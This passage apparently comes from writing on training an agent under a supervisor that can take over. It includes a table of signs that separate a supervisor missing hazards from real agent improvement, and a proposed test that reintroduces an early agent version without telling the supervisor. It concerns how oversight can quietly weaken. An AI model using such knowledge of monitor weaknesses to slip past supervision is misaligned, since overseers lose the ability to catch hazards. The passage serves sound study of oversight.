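| The supervisor misses more hazards | Rise | Little change | No clear gain |
| The supervisor makes fewer needless takeovers | Little change | Little change | No clear gain |
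| The agent has stopped moving | Stay low | Falls | Falls to zero |

An agent may improve while its supervisor becomes less attentive. Both changes can reduce takeovers, so they are hard to tell apart from the count alone. Researchers could test the supervisor separately by saving an early version of the agent and reintroducing it near the end of training without telling the supervisor. If the supervisor takes over from this old agent less often than before on the same routes, the supervisor's behaviour has changed.
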